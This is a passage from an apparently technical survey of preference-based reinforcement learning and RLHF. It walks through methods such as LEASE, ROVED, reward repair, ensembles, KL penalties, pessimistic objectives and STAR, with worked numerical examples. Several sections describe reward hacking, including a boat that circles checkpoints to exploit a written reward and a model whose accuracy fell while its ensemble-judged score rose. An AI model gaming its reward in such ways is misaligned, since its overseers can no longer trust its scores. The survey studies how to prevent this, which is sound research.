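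A confident reward model can also be wrong. In the earlier chatbot example, the reward model had learned that longer is always better. It gave a 1,200-word response a reward of 7.75 and a 400-word response a reward of 2.75, which implies a 99.3% probability that the longer one is preferred, although the true rewards are −6 and 2. This wrong pseudo-label passes a 99% threshold, and training on it widens the gap between the predicted rewards, making the next prediction more confident still. A single human label for the shorter response would reduce the gap with a slope of 0.993, but each wrong pseudo-label increases it with a slope of 0.0067, so about 148 of them cancel the human label.

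### Generating new pairs and filtering them

SURF was designed for agents that keep collecting experience. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, adapt the idea to offline training, where the agent can't act in the real environment. Their method works as follows:

1. It trains a model of the environment on recorded behaviour, so that it can predict the next state from the current state and action.
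2. It trains three reward models on 100 labelled pairs.
3. While the policy trains, it also acts inside the learned environment model, which produces new trajectories to pair up.
4. The reward models label each new pair. LEASE keeps the label if their average confidence is above one threshold (0.85 or 0.95, depending on the task) and the standard deviation of their predictions is below another (0.05 or 0.08).
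5. The reward models train again on the human labels and the labels that passed.

If the three models estimate a clip's probability of winning at 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95, the average is 0.97 and the standard deviation is 0.016, so the label passes. With 0.99, 0.98 and 0.82, the average is still 0.93, but the standard deviation is 0.078, so the label fails the stricter limit of 0.05. LEASE also averages the loss separately over human labels and pseudo-labels before adding the two, so human labels keep half the weight however many pairs the method generates.

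Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's expected loss on new pairs:

$$\text{expected loss} \le \text{training loss} + \eta\,\Omega + \text{complexity} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2(N_l+N_u)}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of pseudo-labels that are wrong, $\Omega$ is the largest possible loss on one label, and $N_l$ and $N_u$ are the numbers of human labels and pseudo-labels. The complexity term measures how flexible the reward model is, and the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, increasing the number of pairs from 100 to 10,000 shrinks the last term from 0.41 to 0.04. But if 13% of pseudo-labels are wrong and $\Omega$ is 3, the second term stays at 0.39 no matter how many pairs the method generates.

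On three datasets for a simulated robot hand, the filter raised the share of correct pseudo-labels only slightly, from 85.4% to 87.4%. It seemed to matter more on two locomotion datasets. There, the reward model trained on unfiltered pseudo-labels predicted rewards in a narrow range, and they matched the true rewards less well than those from a model trained on the 100 human labels alone.

The table gives the average scores of the resulting policies, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. CQL and IQL are two standard offline training algorithms. People labelled the locomotion pairs, while the robot-hand labels came from the true reward.

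| Tasks and algorithm | 100 labels | 100 labels with LEASE | 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, CQL | 59.4 | 64.4 | 64.5 |
| Locomotion, IQL | 65.2 | 66.4 | 77.9 |
| Robot hand, CQL | 59.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| Robot hand, IQL | 67.1 | 71.3 | 70.1 |

In the first row, LEASE with 100 labels matches the results from 2,000 labels, but about 70% of the gain comes from one of six datasets, where results varied widely between runs. In the second row, LEASE closes only a tenth of the gap. Liu and colleagues attribute the weak results to recordings of expert behaviour that cover too few situations, which also limits what the environment model can generate.

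With only 20 human labels, average scores fell by less than three points. Liu and colleagues think this is because the rewards in these tasks are simple. But the scores may not depend much on the labels, since the tasks come from D4RL, where even a constant reward can work well.

### Spreading labels to similar behaviour

Pseudo-labels can also come from a fixed rule. In *Argumentative Reward Learning*, Ward, Belardinelli and Toni (2022) assume that people judge similar paths through a maze similarly. In a maze 1 unit wide, they generated 100 random paths of 20 steps and counted two paths as conflicting if they were ever more than 0.2 units apart at the same step. Their method groups paths that don't conflict, ranks the groups by how often people preferred a path from one group to a path from another, and then extends these rankings to the individual paths.

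Generalising the preferences turned 100 human preferences into 4,115 and raised the reward model's test accuracy from 0.798 to 0.847. The policy trained on the original 100 only moved downwards, while the one trained on the generalised preferences moved sensibly through the maze. With 200 human preferences, generalising no longer improved accuracy (0.896 before and 0.893 after), but it still improved the policy.

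Ward and colleagues then repeated the process in cycles for 15 minutes, using each new policy to generate the next paths to compare. Here generalisation made the result worse, and the final policy ended as far from the goal as the one that had just moved downwards. They found this surprising and did not establish the cause, but a wrong generalisation in one cycle may have affected which paths people saw in the next. The experiment used one small maze, so it is better evidence that the problem can occur than of how often it does.

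### Using bad behaviour as a starting point

Random behaviour is nearly always bad, and a programmer can generate any amount of it without human feedback. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use it to train the reward model before people compare any clips. They collect 50,000 steps of random behaviour, give every step the lowest reward possible in the task, and train the reward model to predict that reward. They also add these steps to the agent's memory and train the agent briefly, so that the first clips people see differ from the random ones. Ordinary preference-based training then begins.

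Muslimani and Taylor added this step to PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and another method, MRN, on nine simulated robot tasks. It significantly improved the final result or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and it never made either significantly worse. At their 5% significance level, chance alone would produce only a few such improvements.

The method also worked with real people. In Muslimani and Taylor's study, 16 participants gave 40 comparisons to teach a simulated pendulum to swing up and 48 to teach a pole on a cart to do the same. On both tasks, the method significantly beat PEBBLE in final performance or speed of learning. Muslimani and Taylor also surveyed 45 preference-learning studies and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithms on people other than the authors.

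The method assumes that every step in the data should get a reward close to the minimum. If a robot arm moving at random sometimes touches the door handle, the reward model learns to give touching the handle a low reward. These rewards are only a starting point, so later human comparisons can correct the mistake, but this uses up some of the comparisons the method was meant to save. The risk is greater with data from partly trained policies, which take more useful actions. In three tests, the method used data from policies that had reached 15–20% of full performance on related tasks, and it still worked about as well as with data from the task itself.

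### Learning the environment before the task

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* makes no assumption about whether the recorded behaviour is good or bad. The method first learns from the recordings which states tend to follow from which actions, without any reward. It trains two networks, $F$ and $B$, so that

$$F(s,a,z)^\top B(s') \approx \text{how often the agent will later visit } s'$$

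with later visits counting for less. Here $z$ is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that specifies a task, and the agent learns a policy for every $z$. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features in $B$, choosing a task only requires finding the right $z$.

Comparisons supply it. Let $b_A$ be the average of $B$ over the steps in clip A. The method looks for the $z$ that best explains people's choices through

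$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\cos(z, b_A) - \cos(z, b_B)\big)$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The difference can't exceed 2, so the predicted probability always stays between 0.12 and 0.88 and the scores can't inflate as they do with the standard loss. The method then fine-tunes both networks with the same comparisons.

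With 2,000 comparisons from a simulated teacher, this method averaged 763 out of 1,000 on four tasks with a two-legged walker, while the best of five other offline methods averaged 254. On a four-legged robot, the averages were 847 and 631. Fitting an ordinary reward model first, then using it with the same pretrained networks, gave 714 on that robot, so the pretraining accounts for only part of the improvement.

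Performance fell slowly as the number of comparisons shrank. On the four-legged robot, cutting comparisons from 2,000 to 200 reduced performance by about 10%. On the two-legged walker, once the method had fewer than 500 comparisons, it fell less than 10% behind a rival that had access to 10,000 true rewards.

Saving labels this way depends on a large supply of varied recordings. Each robot had 5 million steps. In a simulated maze, most of the recordings came from the top left. The method scored 927 when the goal was there and 6 when it was at the bottom right, where the agent had rarely been. More comparisons would probably not help much there, because the networks were trained on too little data from that area to represent it well.

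The results with human labels are harder to interpret. On a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, the method scored 89 with one dataset and 70 with another, while an older method scored 75 and 76 on the same two. But these human labels contradicted the true reward more than half the time, so the scores may depend more on the recordings than on the comparisons.

### Borrowing from earlier tasks

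A robot that has learned to open windows and drawers should need fewer comparisons to learn to open a door. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, pretrain a reward model on comparisons from ten earlier tasks. They don't simply look for the reward model that fits all the tasks best on average, since one task may reward what another punishes. They look for parameters $\psi$ that fit each task well after a small update on that task's comparisons $D_i$:

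$$\min_\psi \sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L(\psi, D_i),\; D_i\big)$$

The expression in the outer brackets is the reward model after one step of training with learning rate $\alpha$. For a new task, people answer a few questions and the reward model adapts to their answers. Whenever new answers arrive, it restarts from the pretrained parameters and adapts to all the answers so far. Continuing to train from the previous parameters worked less well.

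Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on six new robot-arm tasks with a simulated teacher, using a twentieth of the comparisons in PEBBLE's original budgets. The method reached nearly 100% success on almost all of the tasks, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful with the same reduced budget. This count excludes the comparisons needed for the ten earlier tasks. Hejna and Sadigh generated those from known rewards, but someone without such rewards would need another source.

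Because fewer comparisons were needed, it was practical to have real people make them, and the method again did better than PEBBLE in most cases. Hejna and Sadigh also trained policies in simulation and moved them to a real robot arm. The arm came within about 6 cm of its target positions on average, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE.

The method assumes that the new task resembles the earlier ones, which was not true of closing a door. The robot can close a door by knocking its arm into it, but the pretrained reward model rewarded it for grasping the handle first, as the earlier tasks had presumably required. PEBBLE, which did not learn from the earlier tasks, made real progress. Hejna and Sadigh expect that starting from scratch would work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones.

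### Learning from public votes

Language-model developers can draw on much larger collections of preferences. Wang, Lin and colleagues (*WorldPM*, 2025) built 15 million comparisons from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. Each comparison pairs two answers to the same question, and the one with more net upvotes is treated as preferred. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these comparisons, then fine-tuned the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter models on smaller datasets of ordinary preference labels.

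The table shows how much the forum pretraining raised accuracy after fine-tuning, as an average over the 18 published accuracy tests.

| Comparisons for fine-tuning | Gain, 7 billion parameters | Gain, 72 billion parameters | Tests on which the larger model got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 | 2.6 points | 3.3 points | 1 |
| About 100,000 | 1.2 points | 1.4 points | 5 |
| About 800,000 | 1.3 points | 0.3 points | 7 |

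Pretraining helped most when there were few comparisons for fine-tuning. With 7,000 comparisons, it raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 61% to 69% on a coding test and from 70% to 77% on a mathematics test. With 800,000, it made almost no difference to that model's accuracy on average. The three fine-tuning datasets also differ in content, so size may not be the only reason the benefit varied.

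Forum votes are a useful substitute only if forum users value the same things as the people the model is for. With more forum data, the largest model kept improving on tests with right and wrong answers and on tests with deliberately flawed responses, but no model kept improving on tests of subjective preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that style is part of the reason. As pretraining went on, the reward models relied less on length and formatting, while some of the human and AI judges in the subjective tests favoured longer, more elaborate responses.

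The training runs also show why reward models trained on small datasets tend to prefer longer answers. Early in pretraining, a reward model was right on 82% of pairs in which forum users preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose slowly over millions of comparisons. A reward model trained on only a few thousand comparisons may never get past this early stage.

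### Asking another model to judge

A vision-language model can compare robot clips against a description of the task, such as "open the door". Large vision-language models are slow, take a lot of compute to query, and make mistakes. An embedding model needs less compute. It turns text and images into lists of numbers that are similar when the text and image match. The similarity between the description and each camera image serves as a rough reward, and the clip with the higher total is labeled as the better one. But an image of a gripper resting on the handle of a closed door may score about as high as an image of one opening it.

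*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) introduces ROVED, a method that splits the labelling between an embedding model and a more reliable labeller, which can be a person or a larger model. The embedding model first labels every pair. ROVED then calculates the surprise of each label under the reward model. If the reward model gives the labelled winner a probability of $q$, the surprise is $-\ln q$.

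Suppose the lower threshold is 1 and the upper one is 3:

| Probability the reward model gives the labelled winner | Surprise | What ROVED does |
|---|---|---|
| Above 37% | Below 1 | Keeps the label |
| 5% to 37% | 1 to 3 | May ask the reliable labeller |
| Below 5% | Above 3 | Reverses the label |

The lower threshold changes during training, and the budget limits how many uncertain pairs go to the reliable labeller. The answers train both the reward model and two small layers on top of the embedding model. Those layers also learn to predict which action the robot took between two images, which helps them detect small movements that matter for the task.

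On simulated robot-arm tasks, Ghosh and colleagues matched or beat PEBBLE with 50–80% fewer answers from the reliable labeller. When they reused an adapted embedding model on related tasks, the total reduction rose to 75–90%.

ROVED sends only moderate disagreements to the reliable labeller, so two kinds of error never get checked. If the embedding model and the reward model make the same mistake, ROVED keeps the wrong label. If the embedding model is right but the reward model is confidently wrong, ROVED reverses a correct label and trains the reward model on its own error. Having a person check a small random sample of the kept and reversed labels would show how often these errors occur.

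### Repairing a hand-written reward

Sometimes people can write a reward that is nearly right but has a loophole. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps such a reward and uses comparisons to learn a correction $g$:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows the action. The method, called Preference-Based Reward Repair, trains a policy on the current reward and asks people to compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as an older controller that behaves acceptably. If the new policy has found a loophole, the comparison is likely to expose it. The method then updates the correction, trains the policy again and repeats the process.

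Suppose a boat-racing program earns 1 point per checkpoint. A boat that finishes the race passes 10 checkpoints, while one that circles through the same few passes 30. A person prefers the boat that finishes. The correction could explain this by adding 25 points to finishing or by taking 25 points away from circling, since both put finishing 5 points ahead. The method favours the second option through its loss:

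$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{ranked correctly}} \big[g(A)^2 + g(B)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{ranked wrongly}} g(\text{winner})^2$$

The first term is the standard preference loss. The second discourages changes where the written reward already agrees with the person. The third discourages changes to the winner's reward where the two disagree, so most of the correction applies to the loser's reward. Both penalties shrink over the rounds, so the method can later correct other kinds of error.

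On benchmark tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons to produce a good policy than learning a reward from scratch, and it also outperformed fitting a correction with the standard loss alone. The number of comparisons needed for a repair depends on the written reward, because a comparison can only correct the reward's errors on the behaviour it shows. A reward with a single loophole that the policy always exploits may need few comparisons, while one with many loopholes may need a new batch each time the policy begins to exploit another.

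For a variant of the method, and for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows as $\sqrt{T}$, so halving the average shortfall per round takes about four times as many rounds. An earlier method that learns the reward from scratch has the same guarantee apart from constants, so the theory doesn't explain the saving in the experiments. That saving probably comes partly from starting with a written reward, but the choice of trajectories to compare and the new loss also contributed substantially.

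The penalties work best when the written reward's main fault is scoring some bad behaviour too high. If it scores a good behaviour too low, the policy may never do it, and people can show that they prefer it only if the reference policy does it. The written reward can also be flawed even when it ranks a pair correctly. If a boat that finishes passes more checkpoints than one that circles slowly, the written reward ranks them as the person does, and the second term of the loss discourages correcting the reward for circling.

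## Limiting the damage from an unreliable reward model

Even with extra information, a reward model learned from few comparisons will be wrong about some behaviour. Developers can limit the damage by making the reward model less confident, or by restricting the policy where the scores may be wrong.

### Softening the labels

Label smoothing stops scores from inflating by lowering the target probability for the person's choice from 1 to $1-\varepsilon$. If the person chose A, the loss becomes

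$$L = -(1-\varepsilon)\log P(A \succ B) - \varepsilon \log P(B \succ A)$$

This is lowest when $P(A \succ B) = 1-\varepsilon$, so the best gap between the two scores is finite:

$$\Delta^* = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

A target of 0.99 gives a gap of 4.60, 0.95 gives 2.94 and 0.9 gives 2.20. Beyond that gap the loss rises again.

The same target applies to slight and overwhelming preferences, which can distort the scores. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, and the target is 0.95. The score gap that matches this target is 2.94, but the three gaps can't all be 2.94, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. The best compromise is a gap of 2.31 between A and B, 2.31 between B and C, and 4.62 between A and C.

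Smoothing also limits the reward gap only between responses that people compared. If a chatbot's reward model is linear in response length and scores 200-word responses 2.94 higher than 100-word ones, it still scores 1,200-word responses about 32 higher than 100-word ones.

### Several reward models

An ensemble of reward models can serve as a safeguard as well as help to choose questions. Developers can train the policy on the average of the members' scores, the average minus a multiple of the variance, or the lowest score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that using the lowest score stops the policy from exploiting a response that some members overestimate, as long as at least one member doesn't.

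Using an ensemble of reward models can work well. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that with ensembles and only a small KL penalty, performance stayed close to its best even after 10,000 training steps, although 25% of the labels were wrong.

But shared errors limit the benefit, as they do when choosing questions. Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of the average of $K$ members then has a variance of

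$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, this is 0.67 for three members and 0.55 for ten, and it never falls below 0.5. Taking the lowest score doesn't help with a shared error either.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found such shared errors in language models. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning differed, but the policy still exploited errors that all the members made. Even combining quite different models may not prevent this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained on the average judgment of four language models, itself included. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first, then fell while the four models' average judgment of it kept improving.

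### Staying near the starting policy

Developers of language models usually subtract a penalty for the KL divergence from the initial policy $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi \; \text{average of } r(x,y) \; - \; \beta_{\text{KL}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

In practice, the penalty applies to every token, while the reward model's score is added only at the end of the response. The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies each response's initial probability by $e^{r/\beta_{\text{KL}}}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

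A modest change in the KL penalty can determine whether a response stays rare or becomes dominant. Suppose the initial policy gives a certain response 0.1% of the time, and that response has a learned reward 5 higher than every other response. The best policy gives it 1.2% of the time with $\beta_{\text{KL}} = 2$, 13% with $\beta_{\text{KL}} = 1$, and 96% with $\beta_{\text{KL}} = 0.5$.

The penalty is the same whether the high score is right or wrong, so a strong penalty also keeps the policy from learning a response that is excellent. Score inflation weakens the penalty relative to the reward, as any scaling up of the rewards does.

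### Assuming the worst plausible reward

Pessimism instead depends on what the comparisons leave uncertain. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of rewards consistent with the data, and $J(\pi; r)$ the average total reward of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. The pessimistic objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \big[J(\pi; r) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}; r)\big]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, such as the one that produced the data. Subtracting its reward removes the constant that comparisons can't determine.

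Suppose three reward models all fit the labels. Action A is familiar and action B is not:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Action B | 3.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

A policy trained on the average chooses B. If the reference policy always chooses A, switching to B gains 2.1 under Model 1 and 1.0 under Model 2, but loses 1.6 under Model 3. The pessimistic policy therefore stays with A.

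With a neural network, nobody can list every reward that fits the data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes an approach that considers all the reward models within a certain distance of the best-fitting one. Changing a feature's weight adds less to this distance if the feature hardly varied in the data. If one feature's variance is a hundredth of another's, the first feature's weight can move ten times as far, so a policy that relies on that feature has a much lower worst-case reward.

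Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ensemble rules are versions of one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln\Big(\text{average of } e^{-r_i/\beta} \text{ over the members}\Big)$$

The formula gives the average score when $\beta$ is large and the lowest score when $\beta$ is near zero. In the example, B gets 1.39 with $\beta = 10$ and 0.49 with $\beta = 1$, while A stays at about 1.0, so the choice switches from B to A. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. This simpler version can give scores that are far too low when $\beta$ is small. With $\beta = 0.1$ it gives B a score of −14.75, although no member scores B below −0.5. The variance is also hard to estimate with few members. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error at about 71% with five members.

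The number of comparisons can also determine how much to trust a score. In *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) learn a range of possible rewards for each trajectory, with wider ranges for trajectories that people rarely compared. They then train the policy to maximize reward at the low end of the range. In one of their examples, a short route looks better on average, but its trajectories are so varied that people compared each one only a few times. The cautious policy takes a longer route with better evidence.

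### STAR: restraining both the reward and the value estimates

In control tasks, reinforcement learning can add its own errors to those of the reward model. Many algorithms learn a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward after taking an action in a state. To update it, they add the reward to the highest estimated value of any action in the next state. If the agent has never tried that action, its estimated value is a guess, and choosing the highest value favours guesses that are too high.

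STAR, a method from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, addresses errors in both the reward model and the Q-function. Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR*, start from PEBBLE and make these changes:

1. They smooth the labels with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, so the reward model aims for a gap of 2.94 between two clips.
2. They train a second, conservative Q-function, using only actions in the agent's memory. Suppose the agent has tried two actions in the next state, worth 5 and 6, and the ordinary Q-function guesses 9 for an untried one. The ordinary update would use the 9, while a conservative update can use at most the 6.
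3. They turn the conservative Q-function into a reference policy $\hat\pi$, which favours actions with high conservative values, and penalise the trained policy for moving away from it:

$$\max_\pi \; \text{average of } \big[\,Q(s, \pi(s)) - 0.1\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)\,\big], \qquad \hat\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\hat Q(s,a)}$$

(The published formula adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, presumably by mistake.) This reference changes as the agent gains experience, unlike the starting policy of a language model.

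Bai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the conservative values are never higher than the best achievable values and equal them once the agent has tried every action in every state. But both use the learned reward, so if the reward model overrates an action the agent has often tried, the conservative Q-function overrates it too.

STAR was tested on six simulated tasks, with a simulated teacher that made no labeling errors. The budgets were 100 labels each for running, pressing a button and opening a window, 200 for two-legged walking, 1,000 for four-legged walking, and 4,000 for sweeping an object into a hole. In the table, a score of 1 means that the policy performed as well as one trained on the true reward.

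| Method | Locomotion | Robot arm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| PEBBLE | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| MRN | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| STAR | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Removing either part of STAR made the results worse, and removing both did the most damage:

| Task | STAR | No label smoothing | No policy penalty | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running (return) | 714 | 609 | 580 | 492 |
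| Open a window | 65% | 50% | 41% | 10% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 81% | 60% | 51% | 42% |

On the running task, STAR's value estimates were 7% too high, compared with 25% for MRN and 32% for SURF. The researchers also taught simulated robots four new behaviours, including a backflip and a high jump, using 50 human comparisons per behaviour.

The offline experiments used 100 to 1,000 human labels per task, and their results are less impressive. Bai and colleagues report a 29.7% improvement over the state of the art, but that figure compares STAR with an older method, IPL. DTR, a stronger method in the same table, is only about 4% behind STAR. Also, most of the tasks come from D4RL, which is often a weak test of a reward model.

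SEER, STAR's predecessor, combined label smoothing with conservative value estimates (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation*).

### Planning against the worst model

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, apply pessimism to offline learning. Their method, Model-based Conservative Planning, first fits a reward model $\hat r$ and a model of the environment $\hat P$ to the data. It then solves

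$$\max_\pi \min_{r,P}\; J(\pi; r, P) - J_{\text{ref}}(r) + \lambda_1 E_1(r) + \lambda_2 E_2(P)$$

Here $J_{\text{ref}}(r)$ is the average reward of the reference trajectories. $E_1$ measures how much $r$ differs from $\hat r$ in the reward gaps it assigns to the labelled pairs, and $E_2$ measures how much $P$ differs from $\hat P$ on the recorded steps. Training alternates between finding the models that make the current policy look worst and improving the policy against them. The penalties replace an explicit set of plausible models, which would be impractical to search.

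Like the guarantees for other cautious methods, this method's guarantee requires only partial coverage, meaning that the data need to cover just one good policy. The learned policy's shortfall from that policy again grows with the good policy's coverage coefficients and shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ labelled pairs, apart from an error that more training removes. The data always cover the policy that produced them, so the learned policy should be at most slightly worse than that policy when $N$ is large.

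However, the bound also grows with a measure of how far the policies produced during training move from the data, so data that covers one good policy is not quite enough if training passes through unfamiliar behaviour. The theorem also assumes that the true reward and environment are among the models considered, and its values for $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ depend on coverage coefficients that developers wouldn't know.

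On eight robot-arm tasks, the method had the best average rank but not the best average success rate. APPO is another cautious offline method.

| Method | Success, 500 labels | Success, 1,000 labels | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 49% | 51% | 2.9 |
| APPO | 54% | 56% | 2.8 |
| Model-based Conservative Planning | 49% | 54% | 2.3 |

The results behind the average varied widely by task. With 500 labels, the new method succeeded at pressing a button 56% of the time, compared with 10% for the standard reward model. On a sweeping task, it succeeded only 11% of the time, compared with 87% for the standard model.

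### Removing rewards batch by batch

Wrong labels make it harder to decide which rewards are plausible. If a method discards every reward that contradicts any label, one mistake eliminates the true reward for good. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, avoid this by judging each reward on a whole batch of labels. If a batch has $N$ labels and the researchers allow a fraction $\gamma$ of them to be wrong, a reward stays in the set when

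$$\text{number of labels it agrees with} \;\ge\; (1-\gamma)N$$

with the right-hand side rounded down. With batches of 10 and $\gamma = 0.2$, a reward has to agree with at least eight labels. The method keeps 16 reward networks as a sample of the remaining set and chooses pairs on which they disagree, so that either answer removes some rewards. It then plans the robot's actions using the networks' average reward. The caution lies in what it discards, not in how it plans.

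Xie and colleagues compared it with PEBBLE's reward-learning method on tasks with a simulated teacher. The table shows the true reward earned with correct labels and with 30% of labels flipped.

| Task | PEBBLE, correct | Batch cutting, correct | PEBBLE, 30% wrong | Batch cutting, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole | 143 | 138 | 43 | 111 |
| Walk | 444 | 459 | 277 | 417 |
| Stand up | 107 | 135 | 69 | 107 |

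These are large gains, but the experiments set $\gamma$ to the actual error rate and apparently flipped the same share of labels in every batch. Real mistakes would be less evenly spread. If each label independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, 32% of batches of 10 contain more than two mistakes. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the true reward is certain to survive only if no batch has more than two, and across ten batches, the chance of that is about 2%. A reward close to the true one might still survive, but the proof no longer applies.

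A larger $\gamma$ provides some protection against wrong labels. On the walking task with 20% of labels wrong, $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.3$ did about equally well, and $\gamma = 0$ did much worse. Xie and colleagues expect a larger $\gamma$ to require more labels, because each batch removes fewer rewards.

### The price of caution

In the two-action example, the pessimistic policy never tries B, even though two of the three models score it higher. If Model 1 is right, the policy loses 2.1 in reward every time. A cautious policy may also never produce the behaviour people would need to see to judge whether B is good.

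Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared pessimistic and ordinary training on a language model. Training against the worst plausible reward reached a true reward of at most 0.79, while PPO and GRPO, two ordinary algorithms that do not account for the reward model's errors, reached 1.20 and 1.27.

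Their alternative minimises the policy's largest regret across the plausible rewards, where regret is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the same reward. In the example, the largest regret is 2.1 for always choosing A, 1.6 for always choosing B, and 0.9 for choosing B 57% of the time. This approach reached a true reward of 1.43, the highest in the comparison.

Training can also restrain individual updates to the policy. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to move a response from above average to below average, or the reverse. They then give responses that would switch easily less influence on the policy. This method needs only one reward model, and in most of their tests it achieved a better win rate than an ensemble with a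 variance penalty.

### How strong the restraint should be

The best amount of smoothing depends on the number of labels. In STAR's tests, tasks with fewer labels did best with more smoothing. Even $\varepsilon = 0.01$ helped noticeably, while very large values distorted the reward.

Both too much and too little caution can do harm. In Model-based Conservative Planning, a larger $\lambda_1$ keeps the worst-case reward closer to the best-fitting one, so it means less caution. With 1,000 labels, success rates changed as follows:

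| $\lambda_1$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 95% | 98% | 99% | 95% | 86% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 32% | 34% | 31% | 24% | 20% |

Setting either $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$ to zero almost stopped learning on another task, which involved pulling a lever. Wang and Zhou attribute this to over-optimism, but excessive pessimism is a more likely explanation, because a zero penalty lets the search pick a worst-case model regardless of how well it fits the data.

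*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that weakening the KL penalty during training worked clearly better than keeping it fixed, and that periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one worked better still. Replacing the reference lets the policy move further in total while each stage stays close to behaviour that scored well in the previous one, but it also allows errors to build up from stage to stage.

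Theory gives developers little help in choosing how strongly to penalise unfamiliar responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses best-of-N sampling with such a penalty. In its simplified model, the right penalty is proportional to how much weight the reward model puts on features that don't affect the true reward. In simulations, researchers can find a good strength by checking the true reward. When real people make the comparisons, developers can train policies with several strengths and use some of their remaining comparisons to judge which policy behaves best.

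## Rewarding closeness to behaviour people preferred

Restraining a reward model limits how far the model's errors can mislead the policy. Other methods depend less on exact scores. They learn what preferred behaviour looks like and reward the policy for being close to it, so behaviour unlike anything people preferred earns little reward.

Suppose people have compared clips of a walking robot, and the clips they preferred show speeds between 0.8 and 1.2 metres per second. A reward model that has learned that faster is better gives its highest reward to the fastest speed the robot can reach, even if nobody has seen it move that fast. A closeness reward peaks at around 1 metre per second and falls at slower and faster speeds. Methods that use closeness rewards differ in how they define the preferred region and measure closeness to it.

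### A region above a threshold

"Preferred region" is not a standard term, but Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023), in *Controlled Diversity with Preference*, give it an exact meaning. They rescale a learned reward to run from 0 to 1 and define the region as all states whose reward reaches a threshold $\beta$:

$$\hat S = \{\, s : \hat r(s) \ge \beta \,\}$$

If four positions in a room have rewards of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 puts the last two in the region, and a threshold of 0.8 leaves only the last.

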